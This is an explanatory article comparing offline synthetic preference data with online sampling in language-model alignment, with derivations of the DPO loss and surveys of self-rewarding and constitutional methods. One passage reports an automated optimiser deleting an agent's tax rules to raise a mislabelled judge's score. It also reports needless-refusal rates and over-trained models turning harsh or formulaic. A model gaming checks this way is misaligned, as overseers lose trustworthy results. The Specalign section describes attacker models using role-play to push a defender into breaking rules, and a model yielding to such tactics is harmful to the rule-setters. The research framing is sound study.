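# Offline synthetic preference data compared with online sampling in alignment training

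## Preference training and the difference between offline and online data

Alignment training adjusts a language model's behaviour towards what its users and developers want. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Much alignment training uses comparisons. A person or another model marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better, and training then shifts the model towards that response.

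In offline training, developers assemble these comparisons once, before training, and leave the dataset unchanged. In online training, the model keeps producing new responses while it learns, and a scoring system rates them as they appear. Offline training is simpler to run, and it needs no human labellers if other models write and label the responses. Data made this way is called synthetic preference data. Online training takes more computation but gives the model feedback on what it currently writes. When an offline method called direct preference optimization (DPO) appeared in May 2023, it started a fierce debate about whether preference training needs reinforcement learning at all, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject.

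Both routes use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model in training, and its action is a response. The notation $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ stands for the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Since the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

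### RLHF step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older method. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for tasks such as summarising. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

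The process begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. About 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote the examples, and the SFT dataset covered about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors ranked four to nine model responses at a time for a further dataset of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Contractors agreed on only about 73% of the labels, so any method that trains on them has to allow for disagreement.

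The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, does so by treating each label as a matter of probability. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

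Developers then fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The loss is small when the reward model puts the chosen response well ahead.

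In the last step the policy, which starts as the SFT model, learns to write responses that score highly. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing text unlike the reward model's training data, where high scores are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers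 judged only the style of a continuation.

The term $y\sim\pi_\theta$ makes this step online. It means that the formula averages over responses sampled from the current policy, so the trainer has to keep generating new ones as the policy changes. The step also calls for reinforcement learning, because the trainer cannot differentiate the reward through the sampling of discrete tokens.

The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of samples and making several passes of updates over it. It gives each action an advantage, which estimates how much better the action turned out than a separate network, the value function, predicted. To keep the updates from going too far, PPO divides the new probability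 of an action by its probability at the time of sampling and clips that ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Moving the ratio past this range in the favourable direction does not improve the training objective any further.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value function. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, 64 in that paper. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no learning signal for that prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that removing the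 value function avoids keeping an extra full set of model weights in memory, though GRPO tends to need many more samples per prompt. The reward can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the final answer. The second approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective with neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. Their argument starts by solving the objective on paper. For a single prompt, the best policy maximises

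$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimise, and the reward can move inside the logarithm because $r/\beta=\log e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not add up to 1, so they do not form a probability distribution until one divides them by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. After that division the expression equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the new distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical.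 The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A toy case shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose only two responses exist, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the best policy picks the better response 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it picks the better response almost always, with odds of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1.

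The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues instead read it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is a preference probability with no reward model and no impossible sum. The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the optimal one and to make the observed labels as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

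$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big).$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward. Computing it requires the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a trainer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert puts the resulting saving in peak memory at 50%.

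Take $\beta=0.1$, the value that Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used for DPO. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are the same, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx0.693$. Suppose that after some updates the log-probability of the chosen response stands 2 above its reference value and that of the rejected response stands 1 below. In plain probabilities, the chosen response has become about 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The margin inside the logistic function is

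$$0.1\times\big(2-(-1)\big)=0.3,$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)\approx0.554$. The implied probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response has gone from 0.5 to only 0.574, so the pair still exerts a good deal of pull. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of the next update, raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-0.3)$, or about 0.043. Had the policy moved the other way, to a margin of −0.3, the loss would be 0.854 and the weight about 0.057. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly count for more.

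The loss would also be 0.554 if the chosen response fell by 1 and the rejected one fell by 4, because DPO controls only the gap between the two, not their absolute levels. Lambert lists this among the method's weaknesses.

The DPO loss is an average over the preference pairs in a dataset, and it doesn't require responses from the current policy. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues described, the reference model writes both responses and people label them. They expected developers to often prefer reusing public datasets, whose responses may come from another model. In that case, they advised first training the starting model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the source of the data. DPO began as an offline method, but the loss applies equally to pairs the policy has just written, so developers can run it online by generating responses during training.

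### Who writes, who labels, and when

Since the loss function does not settle the matter, a description of preference training has to specify three things about the data.

Preference training setups differ in who writes the responses, who labels them, and when the responses are sampled. The responses can come from a person, the policy itself, or a teacher model, which is any model other than the policy. Paid contractors labeled *InstructGPT*'s preference pairs, but labels can also come from a reward model, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, a program that checks answers, or the policy. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes online versions of DPO and related methods that use labels from reward models, people, or language-model judges. Sampling can happen once before training, occasionally during it, or at every update.

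Whether preference data is offline or online depends on when the responses are sampled, although discussions often assume that offline data must come from a teacher and online data must involve people. In the method of Guo and colleagues, the policy is a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and it writes two responses to a prompt at each training step. A large version of PaLM 2 picks the better one, seeing the pair in both orders so that position does not affect the result, and the DPO loss updates the policy. The sampling is therefore online, even though a teacher labels the responses and no person takes part. If the policy also judged the responses, the data would be self-labelled but still online.

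A response is on-policy if it comes from the current version of the policy being trained, and off-policy if it comes from any other model, including an earlier version of that policy. *BPO* (2024) warns against treating "online" and "on-policy" as synonyms, because training is online if new samples from intermediate versions of the policy keep entering the data, but on-policy only if every update uses samples from the version being updated.

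Guo and colleagues distinguish two possible sources of mismatch between off-policy data and the policy being trained. A different model, such as a teacher, may have written the dataset. The policy also changes during training while the dataset stays fixed, so a mismatch develops gradually even if the starting policy wrote all the data. Self-generated offline data removes only the initial mismatch, while sampling from the current policy at every update removes both.

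Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that generates training responses is updated. Their system at Meta keeps two copies of the policy, a learner and a generator, and copies the learner's weights into the generator after every $s$ updates, where $s$ is the sync interval. With $s=1$, each update uses responses from the latest weights, which is online training. With $s=\infty$, the generator stays at the starting policy, which is offline training. Values in between are semi-online, and they tried 5, 10 and 100. In a run of 1,500 updates, such as the one they used for instruction following, $s=10$ means that 150 successive versions of the policy generate the data.

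Iterative DPO is closer to the offline end. The policy trains on an entire dataset, then generates new responses for the next round. PPO is close to the online end but not always fully online, because it makes several updates on each batch, using its clipped ratio to keep the slightly old samples usable. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes speeding up online training by generating new samples while the learner is still working on earlier ones, accepting that the samples will be off-policy.

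The sync interval describes only the timing. Both teacher data and self-generated data have $s=\infty$ if nobody refreshes them, although no version of the policy wrote a word of the teacher data. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments the offline run used responses from the starting policy, so it had no initial mismatch. The usual arrangements are these:

| Method | Who writes the responses | Who labels or scores them | When sampling happens | Sync interval |
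|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO or GRPO | The current policy | A reward model, usually fitted beforehand to human labels | Throughout training | 1, or a few updates |
| Offline DPO on teacher data | One or more teacher models | A teacher model, a reward model or people | Once, before training | ∞ |
| Offline DPO on self-generated data | The starting policy | A reward model, a teacher model, a checking program or the policy itself | Once, before training | ∞ |
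| Iterative DPO | The policy from the previous round | Usually a reward model or the policy itself | At the start of each round | One full round of updates |
| Online DPO | The current policy | A reward model, a teacher model or a checking program | At every update | 1 |

### Where the human labels enter

Even in online reinforcement learning from human feedback, people seldom rate responses while the model trains. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and a reward model trained on contractors' earlier comparisons scored every response. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy. They did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models. Guo and colleagues consider fresh human labels during training usually infeasible because they are expensive and difficult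 to collect.

A few projects have collected new labels during training. Ziegler and colleagues did this for summarisation, pausing whenever labels ran short and retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 new comparisons, though they used a large reward model to simulate the human choices. They compared this with a periodic scheme that collects 400 batches at a time from the latest policy, then trains a new reward model and a new policy from the original starting points. DeepSeek also tried updating the reward model on the policy's latest samples, with 10% of older data mixed in. Its labels came from checking the answers to mathematics problems, so a reward model can be updated throughout training without human labels.

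The term "offline" can be misleading in these projects. Ziegler and colleagues, and later Asghari and colleagues, call a run offline when all the human or simulated labels are for the original model's responses. The theoretical survey *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes offline from online RLHF by whether more preference data can arrive during learning. Yet in the "offline RLHF" of Asghari and colleagues, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and a fixed reward model scores them. Judged by the sync interval, that run is online. When a paper reports that online RLHF beats offline RLHF, the advantage may therefore come from fresh labels, fresh responses, or both.

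Online sampling trains the policy on its own responses, but a fixed reward model has only learned from the responses of an earlier model. As the policy moves away from that earlier model, the reward model has to score responses that are less like its training data. The KL penalty limits this mismatch by keeping the policy near its starting point.

Online RLHF and offline DPO can therefore also use exactly the same human judgments. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, stress how much this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. A program learning a video game online receives the true score of every new attempt, which gives it information that a fixed recording lacks. A language model trained against a fixed reward model receives only that model's extrapolation from the preference pairs that offline training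 would have used directly. Any benefit from online sampling in this setting therefore cannot come from additional human feedback.

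## How synthetic preference pairs are written and labelled

Methods for making synthetic preference pairs differ mainly in how they decide which of two responses is better. The label can come from a stronger teacher model, a list of written principles, the policy itself, or the knowledge of who wrote each response. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) gives the example of a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and every method here can be applied to that request. A model might comply, refuse curtly, or refuse and explain, and the methods rank these responses by different standards.

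### Labels from a teacher model

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the teacher and took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, it drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4 itself, and had each write a response.

Suppose the wifi request is one of the prompts. One model names a hacking app, another refuses in a sentence, a third refuses and explains why, and the fourth suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. GPT-4 then receives all four responses together and scores each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It uses a written description of what each score means and gives a reason for every score. The four responses might average 2.5, 3, 4 and 4.5 across these qualities.

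Harmlessness is not one of the four qualities, and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about safety. The hacking app would therefore lose only if GPT-4 marked it down for something else, such as being made up.

Scoring the responses side by side seems to help. Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 give each response a single overall score without seeing the other three. A reward model that used these overall scores predicted human choices with an average accuracy of 69.9%, against 71.0% for the one that used side-by-side scores. GPT-4 may have applied its standards less consistently when it scored responses separately, though the two versions also differed in how many qualities it rated.

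Labels like these can be used for online or offline training. Cui and colleagues used them to train a reward model and then ran PPO on a 13-billion-parameter chat model, whose average win rate on three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained offline. From each set of four responses, they kept the one with the highest average score as the chosen response and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. They picked at random, rather than always using the worst response, to make the pairs more varied and the task harder. In the wifi example, the guest-password answer would always be chosen, and the rejected response could be anything from the explained refusal to the hacking app.

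Zephyr-7B started as Mistral 7B, a small open model, which was trained with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 and then with DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs. Each run took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, a test of single responses, the larger model was slightly ahead, with 92.7% against 90.6%. Zephyr remained much weaker than proprietary models in mathematics and coding. The SFT step was essential, because a model trained with DPO alone performed terribly.

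GPT-4 graded both the training data and the two chat benchmarks, so some of Zephyr's gain may come from fitting GPT-4's particular preferences. GPT-4 was also one of the models that wrote the responses. If those models were drawn uniformly, GPT-4 scored one of its own responses on about 24% of the prompts.

### Labels from written principles

A teacher's scores don't make the aims of training clear. To state those aims in plain language, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

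The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. Bai and colleagues then used a prewritten instruction to have the model identify what was harmful in its response, and it wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They next told it to rewrite the response, and the new version advised against the idea and explained why. They ran this cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time, and used the revisions as SFT examples. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked nearly as well.

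In the second stage, the newly tuned model generates a preference pair by writing two responses to the wifi request. A separate feedback model receives them as options A and B, along with a principle such as choosing the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The label is the probability that the feedback model assigns to each option. If it assigns A a probability of 0.8, the reward model trains towards 0.8 rather than 1.

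This choice matters because of the Bradley-Terry formula. With a target probability $p$ and a reward gap $d$ between the two responses, the loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(d)=p$. A target of 0.8 asks for a gap of about 1.39, while a target of 1 asks for a gap without limit. When Bai and colleagues let the feedback model reason in writing before answering, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the trained policy drifted towards extreme responses. They fixed this by restricting the targets to between 0.4 and 0.6, so that no single pair could ask for a gap larger than about 0.41.

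A single reward model was trained on 182,831 model-labelled pairs for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled pairs for helpfulness. The policy was then trained against that reward model by reinforcement learning, so the training was online even though the harmlessness labels were synthetic. Over-trained policies became harsh with users or added stock reassurance, telling them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

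Companies now publish much longer rulebooks for their models. In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned one of these, OpenAI's model specification, into offline preference pairs. They sampled sets of 8 to 13 rules, with each set representing one application's policy, and ranked the rules by priority in case they conflicted.

This method would use the wifi request only as a starting point. A planner model picks a strategy for getting round a rule, such as role-play, and an attacker model writes the query, perhaps asking for a scene in which a technician explains how to break into the network. A defender model answers, and a judge model checks the answer against the rules. The attacker has up to five turns. Once the judge finds a violation, the defender's answer becomes the rejected response. The policy writes the chosen response with the rules in its prompt. The rules are left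 out of the final pair, so the policy learns to comply without being shown them. The published algorithm does not check the chosen response for violations.

The method needs a defender that breaks the rules fairly often. GPT-5.2 did so too rarely to yield many pairs, so Wang and colleagues chose a model from the GLM family. The rejected responses are therefore off-policy, and the chosen ones come from the policy under a different prompt.

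Small datasets were enough to improve compliance. Training combined SFT and DPO and used 277 to 720 pairs for each of ten rule sets, at a cost of about four cents per pair. The average compliance score rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. The largest single gain was from 0.70 to 0.92. The rate of needless refusals stayed level or fell in 29 of the 30 runs, so the models had not simply become more cautious. Llama reached lower compliance when trained on the same pairs with GRPO or another reinforcement learning method, but this comparison covers only one model and uses data designed for DPO. Another limitation is that a language model graded compliance, on test cases that the same framework had helped to define.

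### The policy as its own judge

Teacher labels require access to a stronger model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed that requirement by having the policy grade its own responses. They started from Llama 2 70B and a small amount of human data, with 3,200 example responses for SFT and 1,630 examples of how to grade. To make the grading examples, they had a model grade responses that people had ranked, and kept only the grades that agreed with the human ranking.

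The policy writes four responses to the wifi request, then grades each one three times and averages the scores. The grading prompt awards up to five points, one each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being well organised and written as an AI assistant would write, and expert quality. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If they tie, the pair is dropped. The grading prompt does not mention harm, so a thorough hacking guide could be chosen. Yuan and colleagues left safety evaluation to later work.

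The original experiment had three rounds. The first was only SFT on the human data, and the next two were iterative DPO. The second round trained on 3,964 pairs that the first model had written and graded, and the third on 6,942 pairs from the second model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the second model beat the first in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7%, and the third beat the second in 47.7% and lost 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% for the first model to 15.4% for the second and 20.4% for the third.

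The policy also became a better judge, although it received no further grading examples. Its grades ranked two responses in the same order as people did in 78.7% of cases after the first round, 80.4% after the second and 81.7% after the third. Most of the skill came from the human data, since a model trained without the grading examples reached only 65.1%. The wording of the prompt mattered even more, since that model's accuracy was only 26.6% when it graded by choosing among quality levels instead of adding up points.

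Longer responses may account for some of the gain in win rate. The average response more than doubled in length over the three rounds, and judges are known to favour longer responses. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and scores on several knowledge and reasoning tests fell between the first round and the third. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. They expected the improvement to level off but ran too few rounds to see where.

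### Where self-judging loops stall

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later ran the loop for longer in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, with four rounds of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the pairs from each round. The score gap between the chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size. As the policy improves, its worst response improves too, and after a few rounds all its answers to the wifi request might be explained refusals in slightly different words.

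The DPO gradient shows why this weakens training. For one pair, with $\hat r$ for the margin inside the logistic function, it is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big).$$

When the two responses are nearly the same, the two gradients in the last bracket are too, so they nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. The constant may vary from pair to pair, so a small distance guarantees a weak gradient only if the constant does not grow as the distance shrinks.

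Gains from the loop became smaller after the second round, but performance did not collapse. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 11.0% after the first round, then 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. On Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts, the score peaked at 9.4% in the third round and was 8.8% in the fourth, a difference well within the margin of error.

Wang and colleagues fix this by taking the two responses in each pair from different versions of the policy. In each round, the current policy and the original SFT model each write seven responses, and the current policy grades all 14. The chosen response is the current policy's best. The rejected response is the lowest-scoring of the 14, which normally comes from the original model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If the best of these outscores the chosen response, it becomes the new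 chosen response. The current policy then trains on the updated pairs. Because each round needs two DPO runs, they compared two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. The table gives each method's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Starting model | After SFT | Self-rewarding | With past and future responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
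| Llama 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% |

The gains are large for the 7B and 8B models, modest for the 70B model and absent for the 3B model. Most of the benefit comes from the old rejected responses. Using only those for four rounds gave 25.7% on Llama 8B. The method therefore improves on self-rewarding by making half of the data more off-policy.

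The quality of the judge also limits the quality of the labels. When Wang and colleagues replaced the policy's grades with those of AutoJ, a separate judge model, the 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. One reason a policy may judge itself poorly is bias towards its own outputs. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several studies that found this bias in language models, and one in which self-rewarding training made it stronger. The survey also cites evidence that political bias can grow when a model is repeatedly trained on its own text.

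A simplified model of self-rewarding shows how such a bias could build up. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, so the policy rewards whatever it already finds plausible. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the best policy, with $\pi_t$ as the reference model, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

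With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the policy starts by complying with the wifi request 60% of the time and refusing 40%, it complies 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The loop strengthens whichever response starts out more probable, whether or not it is the better one. That can help where the most probable answer is usually correct, and the paper cites reasoning tasks on which log-probability rewards outperform trained reward models. A grading prompt is a less direct form of self-reward, but a judge that favours its own style also strengthens responses the policy already tends to produce.

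Optimising against wrong labels can also make a system worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote an AI agent's instructions to score better with a model judge. A bug had reversed one label, so the agent appeared to be wrong when it correctly flagged missing tax clauses. The system deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job. No model weights changed in this case, but DPO on wrongly labelled pairs also rewards the wrong behaviour.

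One proposed remedy is to train the judge along with the policy. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model also judges its own judgements, and those verdicts become preference pairs for training it to grade. Four rounds of this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding with a similar control on length. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, likewise identifies the judge as the bottleneck and points to Self-Trained Verification, a newer proposal for training it.

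A self-rewarding loop may need more than a better judge. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports a run in which Qwen-2.5-7B was trained on competitive programming with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. The run did not use self-judged pairs, so it does not predict when a self-rewarding loop would fail, but it is a reason to test for lost abilities after every round. The paper proposes a gate that rejects a training strategy if it damages abilities the developer wants to protect.

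### Pairs that need no judge

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that labels responses by their source, so no model has to grade them. SPIN reuses an SFT dataset, in which every prompt already has a good response. That response is always the chosen one, and the policy's own attempt is always the rejected one. If the dataset answers the wifi request with a refusal and an explanation, the policy learns to prefer that answer to its own, even if its own was better.

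Training uses a loss much like DPO's, with the previous round's policy as the reference model. The improved policy then generates new rejected responses for the next round. In theory, the process converges when the policy's responses have the same distribution as the dataset's. Yuan and colleagues see this as a limit, because a policy that matches the human-written responses has nothing more to learn from them.

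Chen and colleagues started with an SFT version of Mistral 7B from the Zephyr project and trained it on 50,000 prompts by contrasting the dataset's responses with the model's own. Its average score on standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 gave comparable results. More SFT on the same data brought no improvement, so the gain came from the contrast between the two sets of responses.

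Chen and colleagues describe the chosen responses as human, but they came from the filtered set of dialogues used for Zephyr, which Tunstall and colleagues state were written by GPT-3.5. In one published pair, about how most commuters in Southampton travel, the chosen response begins by saying that it has no access to current data and then suggests buses, while the rejected one invents exact percentages. The chosen response is more honest, but it is recognisably a chatbot's. In this experiment, SPIN was therefore a way of learning from a teacher model without using it to label responses. Delta learning, which pairs a stronger model's response with a weaker one's, also labels responses by their source.

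SPIN did much worse when Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. After four rounds, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 6.8%, compared with 6.0% for the SFT model and 19.7% for self-rewarding. The researchers attribute this to SPIN's fixed chosen responses, which cannot improve as the policy does. The benchmarks and datasets differ from those of Chen and colleagues, so the two results do not contradict each other, but SPIN evidently depends on a dataset whose responses are much better than the policy's.

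### How model labels compare with human labels

All these recipes except SPIN use a model's judgment instead of a person's. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs and compared their verdicts with GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 agreed with a typical person about as often as another person did. The figures are low partly because judges could declare a tie, so random answers would agree only 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority verdict more often, 68.6% of the time. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4 as judges.

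Average agreement can still hide consistent errors on particular kinds of prompts. Cui and colleagues also compared human and GPT-4 judgements on 266 pairs from three benchmarks, each matching their PPO-trained model against a competitor. The model's overall win rate was 64.3% according to people and 67.3% according to GPT-4. On Evol-Instruct prompts, people gave it 68.1% and GPT-4 gave it 57.1%, while on UltraChat prompts, people gave it 46.3% and GPT-4 gave it 61.0%. These errors nearly cancelled in the average, but a policy trained on such labels would learn both.

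Bai and colleagues first tested whether a language model could pick the better of two responses in 438 comparisons. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, came close to a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels when it reasoned in writing first. In the full experiment, crowdworkers rated the policy trained with AI labels for harmlessness as less harmful than the one trained with human labels. The comparison was not quite even, because the human labels were collected when the instructions had led workers to reward evasive answers, whereas the workers who rated the final models were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Lee and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI and human feedback more directly and, according to Yuan and colleagues, found the two roughly equal.

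Researchers can use a small number of human labels to measure and correct consistent biases in model labels. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this on image generators, where each pair consists of two pictures made from the same description. Of their 5,000 pairs, people labelled 1,250 and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, labelled the rest. Qwen agreed with people on 83% of the pairs, but it made systematic mistakes, favouring a consistent style where people favoured realism.

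Their method, DeDPO, computes the loss with Qwen's labels on all $n$ pairs and then adds a correction from the $n_h$ pairs that people also labelled:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell(\hat z_i)\;+\;\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[\ell(z_i)-\ell(\hat z_i)\big].$$

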